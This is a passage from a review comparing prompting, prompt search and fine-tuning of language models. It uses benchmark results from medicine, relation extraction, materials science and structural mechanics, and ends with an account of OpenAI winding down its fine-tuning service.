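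3. Show all of this to a language model and ask it to rewrite the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same few problems, add it to the pool and test it on a separate validation set.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average.

Keeping prompts that are good at different problems stops the search from endlessly refining one idea. On four tasks, this approach raised scores by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the current best prompt.

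Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, using Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts on every task:

| Task | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
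| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

The two methods learned from different information. If an email sorter sends a lawyer's refund request to billing, GRPO receives a score of zero. GEPA can also receive a sentence explaining that emails from lawyers go to legal, which may be the whole rule the sorter needs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that in such comparisons, richer feedback may explain what looks like an advantage of changing prompts over changing weights. GRPO also gained only one point on HotpotQA in 24,000 attempts, so a longer or better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap. Full fine-tuning with GRPO gave results similar to the LoRA results in the table.

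Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score from 53.0 to 62.0. Running GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised the average to 65.2.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used GEPA on a DeepSeek reasoning model and raised its score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the gain came from rules about answer format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. The result comes from a single search, so another run might do better or worse.

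*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B endorse people's actions about as often as human advisers did. The prompt optimizer GEPA found no prompt better than the original in about 8,000 evaluations. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports that GEPA tends to do worse than reinforcement learning in its environments, and suggests that a few large rewrites explore less well than many small changes to the weights. A simpler prompt search by Chang and Chen (2026) did about as well overall as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but worse on some tasks.

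GEPA isn't clearly the best prompt search method either. It led on two of nine tasks in *PrefPO* (2026), which introduced a rival method. In *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), variants that did less validation led in seven of ten model-dataset combinations. A comparison that uses only one search method may therefore underestimate what a prompt can do.

### Combining prompts and training

Prompt search can also be part of training. A better prompt may produce the first success on a problem the model otherwise never solves, which gives reinforcement learning something to learn from. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA to find prompts for these problems during reinforcement learning. *WHALE* (2026) alternates between training the weights on successful answers and searching for a better prompt and better software around the model. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model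 Programs* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with prompt search in systems that call a model several times with different prompts.

Another combination fine-tunes a model on inputs that already contain worked examples. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this in 32 configurations and found that models trained with random examples gained little from relevant ones later. Models trained with examples very similar to the input tended to copy their labels, and did worse when no similar example was available. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

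Researchers can also add the effect of a prompt directly to a model's internal state. In *ELICIT*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran a model on 16 examples of a task and saved its internal state as a vector. When a related question came up, they added the vector to the model's state instead of repeating the examples. Across 20 tasks and four models, this improved on zero-shot prompting by an average of 11.4% without lengthening the prompt.

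*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) edits a model's weights directly. On grade-school mathematics, the unedited model solved 40.8% of problems without help, 59.0% after the phrase "Let's think step by step", and 67.4% after 16 worked solutions. The edited model solved 59.1% with no help in the prompt. Adding the phrase to its prompt made no difference, which suggests the edit already produced the phrase's effect.

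A prompt that suits the starting model may not suit the fine-tuned one. *VeriInteresting* (2026) studied models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The prompting techniques that worked best for a starting model often made its fine-tuned version worse, so a firm should retest its prompt after fine-tuning.

### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed compute-equivalent gain as a unit for comparing different kinds of improvement. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. If a test score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, a technique that adds 7 points has a compute-equivalent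 gain of 10^0.7, or about 5.

Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains from published results. Most of the prompting, fine-tuning and other techniques they reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

A gain of 5 means that a model trained with five times the computation could match today's fine-tuned model without fine-tuning. But fine-tuning might improve the new model just as much.

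Some results do show the gain from fine-tuning shrinking as models get larger. In the experiments by Mosbach and colleagues, fine-tuning's lead on the misleading sentence pairs was 8 to 12 points for models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights. At 30 billion the lead disappeared, though only with 16 examples and with large differences between runs. *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026) measured how often models correctly applied a particular method of speeding up a program. Fine-tuning raised a model with 1.5 billion weights from 29% to 96%, and one from the same family with 32 billion from 68% to 95%. The gain fell from 67 points to 27, but the larger model had only 32 points left to gain. The share of failures that fine-tuning removed fell much less, from 94% to 84%.

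Other results go the other way. *Technical Report: Full-Stack Fine-Tuning for the Q Programming Language* (2025) found that adapting Qwen2.5 models to Q, a programming language used in finance, significantly improved the larger models, while the reinforcement learning stage did not help the smallest. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) found that the gap between prompting and fine-tuning stayed above 30 points for three versions of GPT-2, but those models are too old and small to support strong conclusions about current ones.

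*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained small add-ons on 17 tasks for checkpoints from a single pretraining run of OLMo-2-7B. The add-ons improved performance on only three tasks after 9 billion tokens of pretraining, but on all 17 from 3.9 trillion tokens onwards. More pretraining made fine-tuning useful for more tasks, at least up to this size of model.

Prompting doesn't work steadily better in newer or larger models either. Ghosh and colleagues found that Mistral-7B learned better from examples in the prompt than Mistral-12B did, and Llama-2-7B better than the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Careful wording seems to matter less in stronger models. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), better prompts improved Llama 3.1 by 7.9% at 8 billion weights and by 4.0% at 405 billion. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reports that asking for step-by-step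 reasoning, once a reliable way to improve generated code, made newer GPT and Mistral models slightly or considerably worse. With a strong model, a simple prompt may therefore achieve most of what prompting can.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as fine-tuning for the task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared fine-tuned reasoning models with their base models. The fine-tuned models led by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost vanished after reinforcement learning at test time made the models familiar with the task. Much of the original gain therefore came from familiarity with the kind of test. This doesn't show that a prompt would have been enough, because the base models also needed training to catch up.

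None of this evidence is decisive. The matched studies all used models far weaker than today's best, and Ghosh and colleagues stopped at 13 billion weights because of the computing required. A decisive test would fine-tune several generations of leading models and compare each with an untuned copy given the best prompt a thorough search could find. It would use tasks on which even the strongest model has plenty of room to improve.

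### When each method has the advantage

Prompting works better than fine-tuning when someone can state the task's rule in words, when there are few labelled examples, or when answers depend on combining facts. It also avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do to a model's other abilities. In one test from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), keeping the learning rate high throughout training increased this damage, particularly to the model's ability to follow instructions.

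Fine-tuning works better than prompting when the pattern is easier to show than to describe, new inputs resemble the training examples, and there are more examples than a prompt can hold. It also suits tasks with so many requests that a long prompt becomes expensive, or with symbols that rarely appeared in the pretraining data.

The number of examples fine-tuning needs is hard to predict. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 specialised tasks, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. The model improved on some tasks with just 50 examples, but barely changed on others until the training set was much larger. Its score before training did not reliably predict which tasks would need more examples.

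A better predictor was whether different examples pushed the weights in the same direction. Je and Raffel measured this on 32 labelled examples that the model was unsure about, and predicted how quickly the model would improve at a task with an average error of 8.6%. The email firm could run the same check before paying to have thousands of messages labelled. It should also try its page of rules as a prompt, since a few hundred labelled emails are enough to test whether the prompt works.

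## General models against fine-tuned specialists

A firm usually chooses between renting a very strong general model and fine-tuning a much smaller one, rather than between a model and a fine-tuned copy of it. The two options differ in size, maker and age as well as in how the firm adapts them. Comparing them can therefore show whether the general model already outperforms the specialist on a given job, but not how much fine-tuning contributes.

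### How general models caught up

In 2020, GPT-3 beat the best fine-tuned models on a few tests. Brown and colleagues reported that, with examples in its prompt, it answered 71.2% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA, while the best fine-tuned system, which could also look things up in Wikipedia, answered 68.0%. GPT-3 did badly when it had to read a passage closely or compare two texts. On the high-school reading exams in RACE, it scored 46.8%, compared with 90.0% for the best fine-tuned model. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) gives its score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, as 71.8. The fine-tuned T5 model scored 90.3.

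By 2023 the best results on medical exam questions belonged to Med-PaLM 2, which Google had made by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, beat it with GPT-4 and a prompting method called Medprompt, which leaves the weights alone. It works like this:

1. GPT-4 goes through the training questions and writes out its reasoning and an answer for each. The researchers keep the reasoning only if the answer is right.
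2. When a new question arrives, a separate model turns it into a vector. The prompt then includes the training questions whose vectors lie closest to it, together with GPT-4's reasoning for them.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

The shuffling helps because language models can favour an option for its position. If an unsure model leans towards option A, shuffling spreads its votes across different answers, so they rarely add up to a majority. For the firm that sorts email, the first two steps would mean showing the model the few past emails most like the new one, each with a note on why it went to its folder.

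On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Medprompt made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist, missing just under 10% of questions instead of about 13.5%. It also scored highest on all nine datasets in a standard medical collection. Nori and colleagues set aside a random fifth of each dataset until they had settled on the prompt. GPT-4 did marginally better on those questions than on the others, so they had not simply fitted the prompt to the test.

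GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM 2 partly because of careful prompting. With a simple prompt, it scored about 9 points lower on MedQA and would have lost. Medprompt also needs the labelled training questions, even though it doesn't train the model on them. Because the two systems started from different models, the result doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have done after fine-tuning on the same questions.

In finance, the specialist lost by a wider margin. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, from scratch on text that was about half financial, so its specialization came from pretraining rather than fine-tuning. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared its published scores with GPT-4's. On questions that require arithmetic with figures from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT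 was slightly better at picking out names in financial contracts. It had also done far better than open general models on Bloomberg's in-house tasks, but nobody published GPT-4's scores on those.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two OpenAI systems on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. OpenAI prepared the first, o1-ioi, for the olympiad by training its reasoning model o1 further on programming and adding a hand-designed procedure that generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped similar ones and chose which 50 to submit. It placed in the 49th percentile. A later general model, o3, reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems without the hand-designed procedure. But OpenAI had also given o3 more reinforcement learning than o1, much of it presumably on programming. The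 company did not report results for a version of o3 prepared specially for the olympiad, so preparation might still have helped.

General models have since begun to do work that used to require specialist biology models. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. Specialist models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result does not show that general models outperform specialists.

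### Medical models against their own starting models

Comparing a specialist with the model it came from can teach us more about specialist training. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, did this for ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The developers of these models had further trained general models, mostly from the Llama family, on medical text such as research articles and clinical guidelines, and some had added exam questions.

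Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt format and examples for each model separately, and counted a win only when the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. On questions about clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. The researchers then fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. After that, the medical versions had a real but small lead on questions of medical knowledge, averaging 1.6 points, and no significant advantage on questions about clinical notes.

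Earlier claims for medical models often rested on uneven comparisons. For example, the developers of one model with 70 billion weights fine-tuned it on a set of exam questions, then compared it with a rival that had received only a prompt. Others used one fixed prompt for every model, or compared their model with rivals of a different size and design. When Jeong and colleagues used a single prompt and no statistical test, the medical models looked better than they were.

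The extra training likely did so little for two reasons. Medical articles are public, and the starting models had probably already been trained on many of them. Clinical notes, with their jargon and frequent grammatical errors, are also very different from articles, so training on more articles is poor preparation for handling them.

So this evidence counts against further training on a field's text, at least when that text is public. It is much less relevant to training on labelled answers for the task, and small models trained that way still beat leading general ones in 2026.

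### Labelling rules that were not in the prompt

One such task is relation extraction. The model reads a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them, such as birthplace or employer, from a fixed list. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned five models with 360 million to 3 billion weights on labelled sentences and compared them with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They scored each model by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses relations or reports ones that aren't there.

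On seven datasets of news, web and encyclopaedia text, a tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights averaged 0.821, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.693 and Claude averaged 0.662. None of the three had examples in its prompt. The tuned model's lead over GPT-5.4 varied a lot:

| Dataset | Relation types | Tuned 3B model | GPT-5.4 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIDS | 4 | 0.820 | 0.791 | 0.03 |
| CoNLL04 | 5 | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.06 |
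| SemEval-2010 | 9 | 0.864 | 0.710 | 0.15 |
| NYT11 | 24 | 0.812 | 0.649 | 0.16 |
| TACRED | 41 | 0.630 | 0.531 | 0.10 |
| Re-DocRED | 96 | 0.727 | 0.559 | 0.17 |
| REBEL | 268 | 0.906 | 0.684 | 0.22 |

The tuned model's lead was smallest where there were only four or five relations and largest where there were 268. This makes sense if much of what the model learned was how each dataset's makers use their labels. When the list is long, several labels may fit a sentence, and the makers will have chosen one by a rule that cannot be inferred from the label's name.

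Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. RoBERTa, an older model of BERT's type that has only 125 million weights and can't hold a conversation, averaged 0.826 after fine-tuning. The tuned models scored 3.2 points higher on average when Christou and Tsoumakas removed the list of permitted labels from the prompt, so the models had evidently learned the lists in training. Further pretraining on about 80 million tokens of literary text, before fine-tuning on relations in literature, again made little difference, changing the scores by at most 0.002.

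GPT-4o labelled one dataset of passages from novels. Its instructions allowed 48 relations, but it also used 90 others. The best tuned model in the comparison scored 0.75 on this dataset and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32. After the researchers mapped the 90 extra labels to "no relation", the scores were 0.76 and 0.44. About a quarter of the gap had come from these labels, which a model not trained on the dataset could not have predicted.

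Training on leaked test questions can inflate a specialist's score. In a dataset of biographical sentences, about 23% of the test sentences also appeared in the training data. Removing them lowered the tuned model's score from 0.917 to 0.903 and GPT-5.4's from 0.832 to 0.820, so leakage explains almost none of the tuned model's lead.

A more serious problem is that the test handicapped the general models. They were given the names of the permitted labels, but no examples and no explanation of how the annotators had applied them. GPT-5.4 ran at its default setting, with no reasoning before the answer. The scoring also required an exact match, and 13% of GPT-5.4's answers on the literary datasets weren't permitted labels. Including the annotators' guidelines and a few dozen examples in the prompt would make the comparison fairer and would probably reduce the specialists' 0.13 average lead,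 though it's unclear by how much.

On one benchmark of small office decisions, a fine-tuned specialist can raise its score just by learning the labeller's habits. Each case describes something like an invoice or a customer's message and asks five questions about it, such as whether to pay, hold or reject the invoice. The benchmark's makers took the labels from a small language model, which they sampled three times per question. They estimate that a system with perfect understanding of the cases would agree with these labels only 70.4% of the time, and they warn that a score much above 75% means a system has learned the labelling model's quirks.

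In *Verdict*, Chouhan and Perry (2026) fine-tuned a model with 395 million weights on 1,200 of these cases, and it reached 80.1%. Jev, a general decision system with no training on the benchmark, scored 73.4%. But on three public reading-comprehension tests, Jev beat every fine-tuned model in the comparison. Chouhan and Perry, whose company built the tuned model, therefore attributed its high score on the office decisions to agreement with the model that labelled the cases, not to better judgement.

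The value of that kind of agreement depends on who did the labelling. If the email firm's staff have always followed an unwritten rule of sending complaints from two large customers to the sales director, copying that habit is part of the job. But if a clerk mislabelled a few hundred emails, a fine-tuned model may copy those mistakes too.

### A calculation in words

Relation extraction is hard for a general model partly because it has no access to the rules. The rules of structural mechanics, by contrast, are in any engineering textbook. *OraclePhys* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) described steel building frames in words, listing each storey's columns, braces, any damage and the sideways load, and asked a model which storey would bend most. A conventional simulation program supplied the right answers.

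Finding the storey that bends most requires the whole description. In one five-storey example, the fifth storey bends most because it has no braces. The third looks weaker because its columns are by far the thinnest, but it has some braces. In a similar case, the untrained model picked the third storey.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 4,000 frames of three or four storeys, followed by further training that included harder frames. They tested it on frames of five or six storeys. On 150 hard test frames, the results were:

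| System | Correct storey |
|---|---|
| Tuned 8-billion-weight model | 73.3% |
| Specialist network that reads the frame as a graph | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no examples | 50.0% |
| Simple formula, 30 lines of code | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 32 worked examples | 43.3% |

The tuned model led Claude by 23 points when Claude had no examples and by 30 points when it had 32. The 23-point gap is the fairer comparison because it uses Claude's better score, though the drop with examples may be due to chance. Claude could reason at length before answering, so it was at less of a disadvantage than GPT-5.4 was in relation extraction.

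However, Li and colleagues did not let Claude use tools, and they acknowledge that a model with tools would probably solve the task. An engineer would run a simulation, and a general model that can write code could do the same. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can teach a small model an unusual calculation that a leading model does poorly without tools, but it does not justify building a specialist model for steel frames.

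The form of the labels also mattered. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on the same descriptions but with different kinds of answer. Training on a full ranking of the storeys raised accuracy on easier test frames from 25% to 86%. Training on whether the frame passed or failed a safety limit did not detectably improve the model's ability to find the weak storey, although these labels came from the same simulation as the rankings. A firm with thousands of records can still lack the data to train a specialist if the records contain only outcomes like "approved" and "rejected".

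The model also learned only a narrow skill. The researchers took a version trained on frames and tested it on a closely analogous problem about heat flow, with rows of material in place of storeys. Its answers were in the right format but no better than chance.

### Questions from papers and textbooks

Medical fine-tuning did not improve strong starting models, but in two other sciences fine-tuning produced specialists that match or beat leading general models. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects 330 multiple-choice problems from materials research. In a typical problem, the model is given the measured strengths of several braided carbon-fibre composites and must choose the strength of another version, whose result the researchers withheld.

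Researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, on 10.9 billion tokens, mostly from materials papers. They then fine-tuned it on 133,000 example tasks, about 23,000 of them on materials. Its score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 58.4%, so the two are level.

Most of the gain came from problems with more than one correct option. The figures for single-answer problems below follow from the other two rows:

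| Problems | Number | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct options | 232 | 16.1% | 38.3% |
| One correct option | 98 | about 85% | about 96% |
| All | 330 | 36.7% | 55.4% |

The scoring of these problems rewards caution. If the correct options are A and B, a model that picks only A gets half a point, while one that picks A, B and C gets nothing. GPT-6 Astra chose every correct option plus a wrong one on 19% of the multiple-answer problems, and the other four leading general models did so on 35% to 49%, compared with only 5% for the tuned model. The tuned model's training included about 3,400 items written to match the format of such tests. Some of its improvement may therefore come from learning when to leave an option out, and the general models might have done the same if the prompt had explained the scoring.

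That can't explain the whole gain. The same training raised the model's score on MatSciBench, a test based on university textbooks, from 58.4% to 72.4%, and its score on another public materials test by 8.6 points. Its average score on six general benchmarks did not fall, though its score on one of them, MMLU, dropped by 2.3 points.

Chen and colleagues kept the test problems and answers out of the training data. They also held out papers from 2026 onward and a random 1% of the rest. Many of the problems come from papers published before 2026, so their model may have been trained on some of the studies whose results it had to infer. The general models may have been trained on those studies too, but their training data probably wasn't mostly materials research.

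In neuroscience, the test and the training had the same source by design. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, used language models to extract facts from one standard textbook as links between two things, such as "the substantia nigra produces dopamine". They joined links into chains, and had another model turn the chains into multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-14B trained on questions with one or two links, first on written-out answers and then by reinforcement learning. The test used chains of three to five links:

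| Model | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untuned | 81.2% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9% | 85.2% | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning on answers | 88.7% | 88.3% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-14B after reinforcement learning as well | 90.7% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 89.5% |

The tuned model's lead over Gemini grew from 3.8 points on three-link chains to 5.8 on five-link chains. Stephen and Jha take this as a sign that the tuned model had learned to combine facts more reliably, since it never trained on chains that long.

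That may be right, but the comparison favored the specialist. It was trained on questions built from the same collection of links as the test and written by the same kind of model, so it may have learned patterns in how that model writes wrong options. Gemini's prompt included neither the textbook nor any examples. Given the specialist's advantages, its win over a model with broader knowledge is unsurprising. The next test should give Gemini the relevant pages of the textbook.

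### What tuning supplied

General models did best on tasks that drew on public knowledge or common kinds of reasoning, such as medical exams, arithmetic on company reports, programming problems and reading comprehension. Fine-tuned specialists did best when the answer depended on a labeller's conventions, or when the input was in a format that few texts use, such as a steel frame described as a list of parts.

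The materials and neuroscience results don't fit this division neatly, because papers and textbooks are public. One explanation is that some public facts appear far more often than others. Thousands of web pages explain how to treat high blood pressure, but a single paper may be the only source for the strength of a particular alloy. A general model's training data may include that paper only once, and the model may retain little of it. If so, whether knowledge is public is only a rough guide to how thoroughly the model's training covered it.

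Private data should favour tuning even more, since a general model can't have seen it, but there is little direct evidence for this. Bloomberg's in-house tasks come closest, but GPT-4 had no published scores on them. The best test would be a task that depends on a pattern spread over 50,000 past decisions that no one could summarise in a prompt.

The evidence on labelling rules is also incomplete, because none of these comparisons tested a leading general model with the annotators' full guidelines. The tuned model's advantage is most likely to hold where the rules are unwritten and can be learned only from labelled examples.

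All of these comparisons put a tuned model against an untuned one, so the specialists' wins don't suggest that small models are better than large ones. Stephen and Jha expect that a leading model would do even better with the same training, and Christou and Tsoumakas attribute their result to adaptation to the task, not to any inherent strength of small models. If anything, the wins are evidence against the claim that a stronger model makes tuning unnecessary, because a very strong model without task training still lost to a weak one with it.

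### Practice that moved into general training

The general models are also hard to call untuned, because developers increasingly train them on material that resembles the tests, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) pointed out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish this from leakage, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data. A developer who adds thousands of grade-school mathematics problems to the training data hasn't cheated on GSM8K, but the resulting model has been trained on the kind of problem GSM8K contains.

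Researchers compared more than 50 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. Models released after November 2023 scored higher than older models trained with the same amount of computation, by about 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. This advantage disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same large set of practice questions for each test. So the newer models had scored higher on these two tests mostly because they had already had more practice.

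Models trained with more computation still scored higher after this adjustment, so general strength did matter. But some of the progress that seems to make fine-tuning unnecessary is fine-tuning the developer has already done. Olmo3 and SmolLM3, for example, are known to have had GSM8K data in their post-training. GPT-4's developers may likewise have trained it on medical exam questions. If they did, GPT-4 was itself partly a medical specialist when it beat Med-PaLM 2.

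By 2026 developers were openly targeting particular families of tasks. According to Kaliaperumal, the Chinese company Moonshot designed the training of its Kimi K3 model around benchmarks for agents, which use tools to carry out long jobs. As a result, leading general models now have their own specialities. In summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing software, compared with 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Sol led on long professional tasks. On each of 14 benchmarks, the better of these two models matched the best score among all six models compared.

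This kind of practice doesn't always carry over to a new test. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. On Witness, a separate set of puzzles, it was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Kaliaperumal considers these results consistent with training on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, though the two tests may also measure different things.

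The remaining specialist wins may therefore reflect what general models have been trained on. Few developers have had a reason to train a general model on 268 Wikidata relations or on verbal descriptions of steel frames. If one did, the specialists' lead on those tasks might vanish within a release or two, and prompting would seem to have become good enough when the extra training had made the difference. A firm can reasonably wait for that to happen if many customers share its task, such as sorting email by written rules, but it can't expect a developer to train a model on habits that exist only in the firm's own archive.

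## What developers and companies do in practice

In August 2023, OpenAI began letting firms fine-tune GPT-3.5 on their own examples without help from its staff, and it later added newer models. In May 2026, it began closing this service. Customers' choices depended partly on prices and on which models they could tune, so the closure is weaker evidence than it seems that better models make task-specific fine-tuning unnecessary.

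### How OpenAI withdrew the service

OpenAI is ending the service in stages:

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | New training for organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | New training for organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| January 6, 2027 | New training for the remaining customers |
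| January 14, 2027 | Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |

A tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires the model it started from. OpenAI announced the January 14 retirements on October 14, giving customers three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement for all four models and for its smallest GPT-5 model.

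Two years earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) had predicted the opposite, that "the vast majority of organizations will develop customized models". By then, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. The job site Indeed, for example, tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain why a job might suit someone. Tuning let Indeed shorten its prompts by 80%, and its monthly messages rose from under 1 million to about 20 million.

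In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI promised to keep investing in customisation. Its main example of fine-tuning was Genie, a programming assistant from the company Cosine. Using a tuned GPT-4o, Genie set a record of 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. By summer 2026, the general model Claude Fable 5 scored far higher on a related test without tuning by any customer. The job site Indeed tuned a model largely to save money, and that reason can remain even when general models become more accurate.

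### Why OpenAI stopped

In the email that Sawers quotes, OpenAI cited better models and cheaper prompting, and said "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI has the usage records, so this is good evidence that demand fell, though the email included no figures.

The limited choice of models may explain part of the fall. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer complained that customers could train only GPT-4.1 variants on example answers, and only o4-mini by reinforcement learning. These models date from April 2025, so customers in 2026 were choosing between a fine-tuned older model and a prompted newer one, such as GPT-5.5. Many could sensibly have chosen the newer model even if fine-tuning would have greatly improved it.

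Another developer in the thread guessed that OpenAI was short of chips, and there is slight evidence for this. OpenAI's *Increased latency on fine-tuning jobs* (2025) attributed delays that September to high load, and the company added capacity. But the delays lasted less than a day and came seven months before the closure began.

The cost of upkeep more plausibly contributed to the decision. OpenAI had to keep training and serving many customers' versions of its models, and it ran automated safety tests on them continuously. Within a month of announcing the end of fine-tuning, it also announced the end of its tools for storing reusable prompts, running evaluations and building agents. Better models don't easily explain why it dropped the prompt tool. These closures suggest that OpenAI was also reducing the number of developer products it maintained.

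Safety is the least supported explanation for OpenAI's decision to close the service. The continuous tests show that OpenAI saw some risk of misuse, but the company gave falling demand as its reason. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, had also extended tuning of two of them ten weeks earlier.

### Who still sells and uses fine-tuning

In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft blog post, davevoutila (2026) wrote that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two models. Existing customers could keep training the models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the tuned versions until March 31, 2027. Tuned GPT-4.1 models were to keep running for a year after training ended. A firm that tuned an OpenAI model through Microsoft could therefore keep it longer than one that tuned the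 same model directly through OpenAI.

Microsoft's *Fine-tuning overview* also lists models from Meta and Mistral, as well as its own Phi models. According to Sawers, Google still offered tuning of Gemini in May 2026, and Amazon offered tuning of Anthropic's Claude.

Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has made fine-tuning its main business. Its service, Tinker, runs customers' training on the company's own chips, while the customers supply the data and decide how to score the answers. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, reported that Tinker was the source of the company's revenue and that the hedge fund Bridgewater used it to make models better at financial tasks. Thinking Machines also released an open-weight model, Inkling, which anyone can download and modify, but it didn't plan to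 make money from Inkling directly.

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) instead attributes weak demand for fine-tuning to services that were too slow, unreliable, inflexible or expensive. Tinker started with 14 open-weight models and has since added more than 20, with between 4 billion and 1 trillion weights. The company reports that customers' tuned models have beaten leading general models at the customers' own tasks, including financial judgement, hardware design and specialised programming. Thinking Machines has an obvious interest in this explanation, as OpenAI does in presenting a closure as progress.

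The forecasting company Mantic is one of Tinker's named users. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, Mantic acknowledges that the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had combined an untuned general model with software that gathers relevant information. Mantic wanted to test whether a model tuned for forecasting would do better in the same role. It needed the gathered information either way, so it did not have to choose between tuning and good prompts.

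Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, told developers that programming companies like Cursor and Cognition were training models more than ever. Sawers reports that Voss described a small elite of companies that have specialist staff and their own chips, and that run reinforcement learning continuously on their products. Most other firms were improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model instead.

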